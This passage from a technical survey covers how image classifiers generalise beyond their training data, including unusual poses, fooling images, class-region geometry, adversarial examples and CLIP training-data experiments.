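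Even when the scores do add up, seeing every animal and every pose isn't enough to predict the unseen combinations. With ten animals and ten poses, 19 of the 100 combinations can determine the rest, provided they cover every animal and pose and are all linked, directly or indirectly, by shared animals or poses. But suppose five of the animals appear only in the first five poses, and the other five only in the remaining poses. The 50 training combinations then include every animal and pose, but the two halves have none in common. Raising all the animal scores in one half by 10 and lowering its pose scores by 10 leaves every training score unchanged but changes the predicted score for every unseen combination.

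Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues proved a more general result in 2023. They describe an image as

x = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each z is a factor or an object's properties, each φ turns it into a component of the image, and C combines the components. For example, φ₁ might draw a cow, φ₂ a fence, and C might place the fence in front of the cow. If the model has the correct C built in, it can learn to produce unseen combinations from training images that include every value of each z and vary enough to reveal each component. The second condition matters when one object hides another. A training set in which the fence always covers the cow's legs can't teach the model what the legs look like.

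This guarantee covers generating images from factors, whereas a classifier has to infer factors from images. Later work by the same group studied networks that do both and found that a network can generate images correctly and still misidentify the factors in unseen combinations. The networks needed extra training on recombined images. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows the correct C, since light, shadow and contact between objects all create interactions.

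In 2025, Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh tested whether larger training sets solve the problem in practice. In controlled experiments, training on a wider variety of combinations improved performance on unseen ones, while adding more images alone did not. As networks were trained on more combinations, their internal features became closer to sums of one part per factor, as in the cow and camel example. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from reliable, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

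### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Rotation is the best-studied way to make a familiar object unfamiliar to ordinary classifiers. Yuille and Liu describe an experiment that tested how well a network detected a computer-generated sofa viewed from different directions. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 1.

| Camera height | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the sofa | – | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
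| 30° above | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 60° above | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The columns give the direction around the sofa. Detection was perfect from two directions at 30° and nearly failed from one of the same directions at 60°. Yuille and Liu suspect that certain views were more common in the training photographs. This is plausible, since few people photograph a sofa from near the ceiling. However, the table covers only one sofa.

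In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues searched systematically for poses that cause errors. They took three-dimensional models of objects that ImageNet-trained networks recognised in ordinary poses, and varied their position and rotation. The networks misclassified the objects in 97% of the possible poses. AlexNet and ResNet-50 also failed on nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, so the failures weren't specific to one design. The 97% figure counts all poses equally, so it greatly overstates the error rate in use, where objects mostly appear in familiar poses.

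In 2023, Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny tested 38 newer networks on rotated objects. Accuracy was on average 29.5% lower than for upright objects. Architecture and training method made little difference, but very large training sets helped. The best network, trained with 300 million images, was only 14.5% less accurate on rotated objects. Larger training sets probably contain more unusual poses, so part of this improvement may come from training on such poses. Every network's accuracy fell further when the objects were also resized.

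In 2024, Netta Ollikka and colleagues compared how well people, image classifiers and general-purpose chat models that accept images recognise objects in unusual poses. Given enough time, people did very well, while nearly all of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, did much worse than on upright objects. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy fell to about the level of the networks. This suggests that people need extra processing to recognise a rotated object, perhaps something like mentally turning it upright. But even when people saw the pictures briefly, they made different errors from the networks.

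Gemini 1.5 was the exception and recognised objects in unusual poses with high accuracy, so even in 2024 not all artificial systems had difficulty with rotated objects. Google has not released the model's training data, so, as with CLIP, the high accuracy could be due to similar images in that data.

### Several shifts at once

Outside the laboratory, an unusual pose may come with an unfamiliar camera and a misleading background. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of ordinary photographs right, 80% of those with new backgrounds and 70% of those with unusual poses. If each change removes the same share of correct answers whether or not the other is present, accuracy with both should be

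90% × (80/90) × (70/90) = 62%.

A much lower result would mean that the changes make each other's effects worse, for instance because the classifier relies on the background when the pose is hard to recognise. Testing one change at a time can't reveal this.

In 2025, Myeongho Jeon and colleagues studied combinations of distribution shifts, such as a new image style together with a cue that had been misleading in training. They trained over 100,000 models and used 168 pairs of training and test distributions from eight datasets. Two shifts together usually lowered accuracy more than one alone. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with others. This is more encouraging than the results on image noise, where training on one kind often gave no protection against another.

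## What classifiers do in regions that contain no natural images

Almost all of image space looks like static, and a classifier has an answer for every point of it. It turns its scores s₁, …, s_K for the K classes on its list into confidences with the formula

confidence in class k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)),

so the confidences always add up to 1. Suppose a classifier of cows and camels receives a square of static and computes scores of 2 for cow and −3 for camel. Its confidence in "cow" is 1/(1 + e^(−5)), or 99.3%. Scores of −98 and −103 would give the same confidence, because only the difference between the scores matters. Fan and Yezzi point out that the list has no category for exceptions, so a picture that fits no class still gets one of the labels.

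Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, since the loss depends only on the scores for the training images. The classifier scores static using parameters that were tuned to photographs.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) searched for such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly changed images at random and kept any new image that raised the classifier's confidence in some class above its level for all earlier images. One version changed each pixel independently, starting from static. Another evolved a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

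For a network trained on handwritten digits, evolving independent pixels and evolving formulas both quickly produced images that people could not recognise as digits but that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, though 45 classes reached at least 99%. With formulas, the median was 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

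Many of the formula-based images contained some feature of the class, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. Such features may be enough to distinguish starfish from the other 999 classes in photographs, but not to identify a starfish among all possible images. Several networks shared some of these features. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the images on a second network with the same design but a different random start, its labels matched the first network's for about 64% of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the labels matched for 17% to 21% of the images, far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

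One possible remedy is to add the fooling images to the training set as an extra class. On handwritten digits this failed even after 15 rounds of retraining, because the program always found new images that fooled the network. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method.

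### Confidence far from the training data

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such networks assign nearly all the probability to one class when the input is far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

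A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided cells, and within each cell every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight path through these cells. The cells are convex, so the path can't return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one. Each score then changes at a constant rate as α grows. If the cow score rises by 0.3 per unit of α and the camel score by 0.1, then, ignoring constants, the difference is 2 at α = 10, for a confidence of 88%, and 10 at α = 50, for a confidence of 99.995%. The proof that confidence approaches 100% needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical rates throughout the cell.

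Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but the network still becomes overconfident at a greater distance from the training data. In networks built from units that respond only near particular training points, confidence far from the data instead approaches 1/K for every class, where K is the number of classes.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. The network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

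### The dimension of class regions

These experiments show that confidently labelled images exist in empty parts of image space, but not how much of the space they occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure this. They define the class region of class c, which they call its perceptual manifold, as

{x in image space : p(c | x) > 0.9},

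where p(c | x) is the network's confidence in class c for image x and pixel values run from 0 to 1. To sample the region, they start from an image of independent, uniformly random values. They then repeatedly change all the values in the direction that raises the confidence fastest, cut them back to the permitted range, and stop when the confidence exceeds 0.9.

They describe the samples with two measures of dimension. The participation ratio is

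(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular axes, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If the samples vary equally in all D directions, the ratio is D. If three directions have variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5. The other measure is the two-neighbour (TwoNN) estimate of intrinsic dimension, whose large values are only lower bounds.

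| Images | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | |
| Class region of a ResNet-50 | over 130,000 of 150,528 | |
| Photographs of one type of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP's region for a description of such a scene | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

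CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region for a text consists of all images whose similarity to that text is at least 0.6. The results were practically the same for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, and the samples for both looked like noise. The high dimension therefore can't come from anything CLIP has learned about bedrooms. Photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple description of their content, so these regions probably exclude most of the photographs that CLIP labels correctly.

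Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the regions fill nearly all of image space, and that the network assigns exponentially many images to a class that people would not assign them to. Their measurements do not fully support either conclusion.

### What the dimension does and doesn't measure

The random starting points alone could produce the highest figures. Independent random values vary equally in every direction, so their participation ratio is 3,072 before the search begins. With N samples in D dimensions, the expected estimate for pure noise is about D/(1 + D/N). Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples in 3,072 dimensions, which gives 3,063, almost exactly what they report for the standard network. In the most fragile networks, the search moved the samples only a short distance, so they kept nearly all their original variation.

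The measurement shows that a class region passes close to almost every random point, but 3,060 is not the region's literal dimension. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixel values, so any image with confidence above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of images that also exceed 0.9. Every class region that contains an image therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, however small the region is and whichever network it belongs to. Networks differ instead in how evenly the samples spread.

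A region's dimension is also a very poor guide to its volume. Shrinking a region by 1% in every direction leaves its dimension unchanged but divides its volume by about 26 trillion. The ten CIFAR-10 regions can't each fill most of image space, because a classifier can't give the same image a confidence above 0.9 in two classes. CLIP's regions may be tiny by volume, since static typically has a similarity of 0.25 to a simple description, far below the threshold of 0.6.

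In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for images that a classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. They started from a training photograph of another class instead of a random image, and allowed the search to move only along d randomly chosen directions. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually hits a given plane but misses a given line, so the number of directions needed to hit a region indicates its dimension. If the search reaches 50% confidence once it has d* directions, the estimated dimension is 3,072 − d*, where 3,072 is the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate exceeded 3,000 for every class, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to turn a photograph into an image that the network assigned to another class with 50% confidence.

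This supports the claim that class regions are easy to reach from almost anywhere, including photographs. But Fort and colleagues found higher-dimensional class regions in networks that were more accurate, had more training images, or coped better with noise and other corruptions. Networks trained on random labels had lower-dimensional ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks was an exception, as it improved performance but lowered the dimension. A high dimension is therefore not in itself a sign of poor transfer.

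### Two explanations of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. On CIFAR-10, the usual rule allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack program has searched for such a change. A better attack might succeed on more images, so the measured value is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

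Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because every image lies close to the region of every class. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the region is a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as the 512 between two random images. At the full 3,072 dimensions, they give it as about 50. (With the radii they chose, the formula gives only about 11, probably because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) Changing every value by 8 levels gives a squared distance of only 3, so the toy model shows how distance can shrink with dimension but doesn't reach the scale of adversarial changes.

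In a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and the search had to move random images further to reach their regions. In one of the most robust networks, with a robust accuracy of 71%, people could recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, which had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most other samples looked like noise.

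The link between dimension and distance is partly built into the method. A sample that the search moves only a short distance keeps the even variation of its random start, which gives a high ratio. Suppose the search adds variation in only ten directions. If the average squared displacement is 20, the ratio falls from 3,072 to about 1,180. If it is 300, the ratio falls to about 34. The 90% confidence threshold is a further complication because it is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Robust networks typically have confidences of 60% to 70% on test photographs they label correctly.

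The trend also doesn't show that a high dimension causes fragility. Most robust networks are trained on adversarial examples, and this training could both improve robust accuracy and change the shape of the regions. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a high ratio doesn't rule out considerable robustness.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and others proposed a rival explanation, that the small changes carry real information about the classes. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label on new photographs from the same source. A small change can reverse these patterns. In the main experiment, Ilyas and others altered training photographs slightly so that a network labelled them as other classes, then gave the photographs those wrong labels. A person looking at the set would see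 dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". A new network trained only on this set still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs.

Closeness alone doesn't explain that result. If an adversarial change merely moved an image across a nearby boundary, without adding a pattern typical of the new class, training on it should teach the network nothing about real cats. But fragile patterns in photographs don't obviously explain why CLIP's region for random letters is as easy to reach as its region for bedrooms. Salvatore and colleagues also object that robust networks seem to change the shape of the whole region, not just ignore particular patterns. The two explanations are compatible, since one describes where the boundaries lie and the other gives a reason training puts some of them there.

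If a classifier relies on faint patterns that a particular camera or file format produces, its accuracy could fall on photographs from a new camera that doesn't produce them, even without an attack. Misplaced boundaries in static would not lower accuracy on photographs.

### Bridges between separate pieces

Fan and Yezzi give another geometric account. Like Brown and colleagues, they picture natural images as separate pieces, and in their model a single class can consist of several. Networks, however, tend to learn connected class regions. To give two pieces the same label, a network therefore has to give that label to a path of unnatural images between them, and the path's route is largely arbitrary.

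One experiment tested whether labelling regions without natural images would improve accuracy, by adding a class of random noise to CIFAR-10 training. Across 12 selections of training images, with five noise images for each photograph, accuracy on ordinary test photographs changed by between −0.3 and +4.7 percentage points, with a median gain of 1.3. The gains tended to be larger with fewer training photographs. Adding images of a single solid colour lowered accuracy.

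In another experiment, they removed training images that the network consistently misclassified, on the hypothesis that these images force it to form awkward bridges. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy on mildly altered adversarial images rose from 39.0% to 48.5%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.3% to 88.9%. The result fits this hypothesis, but removing difficult or mislabelled images could also help for other reasons. None of these experiments tested classifiers on photographs from a new source.

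### Unfamiliar images and rare photographs

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, and tested them on photographs from other collections. In one version, they used smoothed noise images. In another, they searched near each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to be less confident there. The table shows the CIFAR-10 networks' average confidence in their top class, which can't be lower than 10% with ten classes.

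| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on noise almost eliminated confident answers to static but did not change confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains natural photographs of other classes. Fixing errors in regions that contain no natural images therefore does not necessarily fix errors on unfamiliar photographs.

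The same experiments tested a simple detector that rejects an image if the network's top confidence is below a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector also accepted 71.5% of CIFAR-100 photographs when it used the ordinary network. When it used a network trained on worst-case noise, it accepted no smoothed noise but still accepted 71.1% of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

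Newer detectors use more information, such as how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many of them and found that the best choice depended on the network and on how different the new images were. They cite a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks in which none was best for every training recipe. Measurements of a network's last layer can narrow the choice without any unfamiliar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used such measurements to pick a shortlist of detectors for a new type of network. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

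Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images wouldn't make a classifier transfer to them. Most CIFAR-100 photographs have no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, so rejecting them is right. But a photograph of a cow on a beach does have a correct label if the classifier has a cow class, and rejecting it avoids a possible error without supplying that label. The detector may also reject photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

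Cameras almost never produce images like those that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, so errors on them matter mainly where someone has a reason to construct them, for example to deceive a face-recognition system. Rare photographs occur without anyone constructing them, and a classifier can do well on them while still giving confident answers to static. CLIP, for example, does well on ObjectNet, but a search starting from noise easily finds meaningless images that CLIP rates as a far better match for a description than any ordinary photograph.

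## Experiments that control the training data

CLIP scores highly on ObjectNet and on sketches. It may have learned rules from ordinary photographs that also hold for other kinds of images, or its training set may have included many sketches and unusual viewpoints. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to choose what goes into the training set and retrain the model.

Radford and colleagues originally presented the scores as evidence of robustness, because ResNet-101, which was equally accurate on ImageNet, did far worse. Across seven test sets, CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model that never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet. But they also thought CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflected the amount of creative content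 in its training data.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports a search of CLIP's training data for near-copies of test images from 35 datasets. In the median dataset, 2.2% of the test images had a near-copy, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest estimated effect was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs where 12% of the images had near-copies. The search may have missed some copies, because the 400 million training images were too many to check by hand, but copies seem to explain very little of CLIP's accuracy.

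A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images similar to MNIST's handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, while a simple linear classifier that used the raw pixels reached 92.5%. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and that it is naive to hope that a large enough dataset will make everything in-distribution. The comparison with the linear classifier is a little harsh, because that classifier had trained on MNIST images and CLIP had not. Guessing would get 10% right, so a lot of what CLIP had learned from other images did carry over. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's internal features reached 99.2%, so the features distinguished the digits well, and CLIP's errors probably came from matching them to the wrong words.

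### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness, the amount by which its accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

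| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | Accuracy changes, effective robustness doesn't |
| Captions instead of class labels | The same photographs with either captions or labels | About the same trend line |
| Wording of the class descriptions | Over a hundred variations | No more gain than from mixing in random guesses |
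| Contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart | Other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
| Training distribution | Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Higher effective robustness |

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed photographs that had both a class label and the text originally written about them. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of them. They trained one network to match these photographs to their texts, as CLIP does, and another to predict the class labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on shifted data, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

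The caption-trained network reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. At accuracies this low, a modest gain in robustness would be hard to see.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using data that do make CLIP more robust, a set of 15 million Flickr images called YFCC-15M. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, by having it recognise altered copies of the same image. They then kept the 1.7 million images whose accompanying text named exactly one ImageNet class, and trained the network further on those with that class as the label. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and their full texts reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Shifted accuracy was about 53% of ImageNet accuracy for both CLIP and the model without a language network.

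Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help only indirectly, by letting researchers assemble a varied training set without paying anyone to label it. They attribute the robustness to the diversity of the images, but their experiments swapped whole collections, which differ in many ways besides diversity. YFCC might help because its photographs are more varied, or because more of them resemble the test sets.

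### Removing the images closest to the test sets

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility. They worked with LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs, after removing duplicates within it, which left about 200 million images. To compare two images, they ran both through a trained CLIP image network, which turns them into lists of numbers u and v, and computed the cosine similarity

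s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A test image's similarity to a training set is its highest s with any training image.

The similarity between a test image and its closest training image predicted CLIP's accuracy well. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the test sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training set. To check whether this was because unusual sketches are harder for any classifier, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues also changed the training set. Removing the 50 to 150 million images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images did not lower accuracy.

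Such heavy pruning removes much more than near-copies, so for the main experiment they used ImageNet as a yardstick. For each test image, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was closer than that. Suppose a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60 to its closest ImageNet image. A LAION sketch of a similar dog, at 0.75, has to go, but a sketch of a cat, at 0.55, stays. The pruned LAION set is then no closer to any of the test images than ImageNet is. They also added the ImageNet training images to the LAION set, and trained a new CLIP model for each test set:

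| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |

The model trained on the data pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet-trained network with that score would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly, and this model's accuracy on them was some 30 points higher. Training images very similar to the test sketches therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage on them.

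The last three rows are less informative because, by this measure, ImageNet is about as close to those test sets as LAION is, so there was little to remove and no reason to expect a change. The measure may also fail to capture what makes ObjectNet difficult. When Radford and colleagues tried to find duplicates with CLIP's own features, they found that the features depended heavily on what a picture shows, and that different photographs of the same species of flower could have almost identical features. Two chairs in very different poses might also count as close, although the result on sketches doesn't depend on this.

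### Training on photographs alone

Pruning by similarity leaves many drawings in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove that whole region of image space in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They used texture to divide LAION images into photographs, renditions (such as paintings, sketches and clip art) and ambiguous cases such as collages. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as photographs, even if they were computer-generated, and images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions.

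They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, used 13,000 of them to train style classifiers, and kept the rest for checking. They set the classifiers' confidence thresholds high enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted were correct. At that setting, the photograph classifier accepted only about 41% of the real photographs. But they started with 200 million images, so they still obtained 57 million photographs for LAION-Natural and 16 million renditions for LAION-Rendition.

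The test sets also needed cleaning because in several of them, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images were in the wrong style. A model could therefore score points on "renditions" by recognising photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets, which include the ImageNet variants and parts of DomainNet. DomainNet depicts the same classes in photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches and other styles. All four CLIP models trained on about 57 million images.

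| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The loss was about the same whether the training set had 4 million or 57 million photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, but that is an extrapolation, since the largest web collections are over a thousand times the size of LAION-Natural.

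An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, so some of what the model learns from photographs does transfer to drawings. The true figure for transfer may be slightly lower, because LAION-Natural seems to contain a few million images that are not clear photographs. On a separate set of hand-labelled images, 95% of those the classifier accepted as photographs were photographs.

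The mixing experiments show how the two kinds of image complement each other. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions cost less than a point on photographs and gained 23 points on renditions. Random LAION images did almost as well, although only 8% to 14% of them were clear renditions, so even a fairly small share goes a long way. Models that started with more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs seem to teach something useful about drawings, but a model needs some drawings to make good use of it. (For the best overall mixture, the paper's text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption has the ratio the other way round.)

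### Why both results can hold

The two pruning experiments seem to conflict because the earlier one left many renditions in the training set. CLIP kept 89% of its accuracy on sketches after the earlier pruning, but less than half of its accuracy on renditions after the later one. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues ran their style classifiers on the earlier pruned set and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, was still renditions. The same strict count gave about 16 million before pruning, so roughly three quarters of the clear renditions had remained.

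If the test image is a pencil sketch of a dog, pruning by similarity removes the training sketches that look most like it, but leaves sketches of cats and horses, and probably less similar sketches of dogs. From those, a model can learn how pencil lines correspond to fur, ears and legs, and combine this with what it knows about dogs from photographs. Removing every rendition, as in LAION-Natural, leaves no sketches to learn this from. Pruning by similarity therefore mostly withholds particular combinations of style and content, whereas LAION-Natural lacks an entire value of the style factor. In the experiments on poses and combinations, networks also did much better on missing combinations than on missing values.

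Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues asked whether CLIP combines what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. The question is still open, and answering it would require removing all the sketches of some animals from the training data while keeping all the sketches of others.

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained networks comes largely from having trained on renditions. This does not necessarily explain its advantage on other test sets. The model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 as models trained on all of LAION. Those test sets consist of photographs, so removing drawings was unlikely to matter. A matching experiment for ObjectNet would have to remove all photographs of objects from unusual angles, and it is much harder to decide which angles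 are unusual than to tell a drawing from a photograph.

### How accuracy depends on the frequency of a concept

A region can also be present in the training set but thinly covered. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often web collections contain each of 4,029 concepts, mostly the class names and objects that appear in 27 common test datasets. They searched the captions for each concept, ran a separate program to detect it in the images, and counted only the image-caption pairs where both methods found it. Captions alone would have been unreliable, since the image and text had no concept in common in 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M, though only 5% in LAION-400M.

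They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on four collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs. Averaged over concepts of similar frequency, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f.

The slope b varies between models and datasets. In an invented example where a is 10% and b is 10 percentage points, a concept with 1,000 training images has an expected accuracy of 40%, one with 10,000 has 50%, and one with 100,000 has 60%. The first ten-point gain takes 9,000 extra images and the next takes 90,000. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the predicted accuracy would eventually exceed 100%. Some of the published curves already dip slightly for the most common concepts.

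Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because more of the training images for those concepts resemble the test images. They removed the 50 million images closest to the test sets from the 200 million in the deduplicated LAION set. Accuracy fell substantially but still increased linearly with the logarithm of concept frequency. The same relationship appeared for models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with a different mix of concepts.

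The relation is still a correlation across concepts, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. Many of them are species that closely resemble other species, such as the worm snake. Radford and colleagues came closer to an intervention by training the same network separately on YFCC images and on an equal number from CLIP's own collection. Average accuracy was almost identical (29.6% with YFCC and 30.0% with CLIP's collection), but the YFCC network scored 19.9% against 4.5% on species of birds, and 3.8% against 10.9% on models of cars. They suspected that Flickr users photograph more birds and flowers, while CLIP's collection has more cars. They didn't count the images, so the result supports the role of frequency but doesn't measure its effect.

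Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

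These counts are rather coarse for studying transfer, because a million photographs of cows on grass give the same f as a million varied pictures of cows. The formula is also undefined at f = 0, so it describes how quickly a model learns a concept from examples but does not describe how the model handles a concept absent from its training data.

### Tests built to lie outside web data

If a web collection covers the usual test sets, one can try to build a test that it doesn't cover. LAION-C, the set of six strange distortions on which the best vision models of 2024 matched or beat people, was meant to be such a test. Li and colleagues give two measurements as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar. The Fréchet inception distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so the LAION-C images are less like the training images. Models trained on web data also do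 much worse on LAION-C.

Lower accuracy on a distortion is weak evidence that the distortion is unfamiliar to a network, because it can also be difficult by destroying more of the picture. To check how much usable information remained, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network, pretrained on LAION, on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. The table compares its accuracy before and after fine-tuning with the best scores they list for other networks and for people. With 16 classes, guessing would get about 6%.

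| Distortion | Before further training | After | Best network | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45% | 81% | 54% | 58% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51% | 94% | 58% | 55% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 70% | 97% | 78% | 79% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88% | 98% | 99% | 63% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64% | 90% | 81% | 40% |
| Pasted patches of other pictures | 25% | 67% | 53% | 36% |

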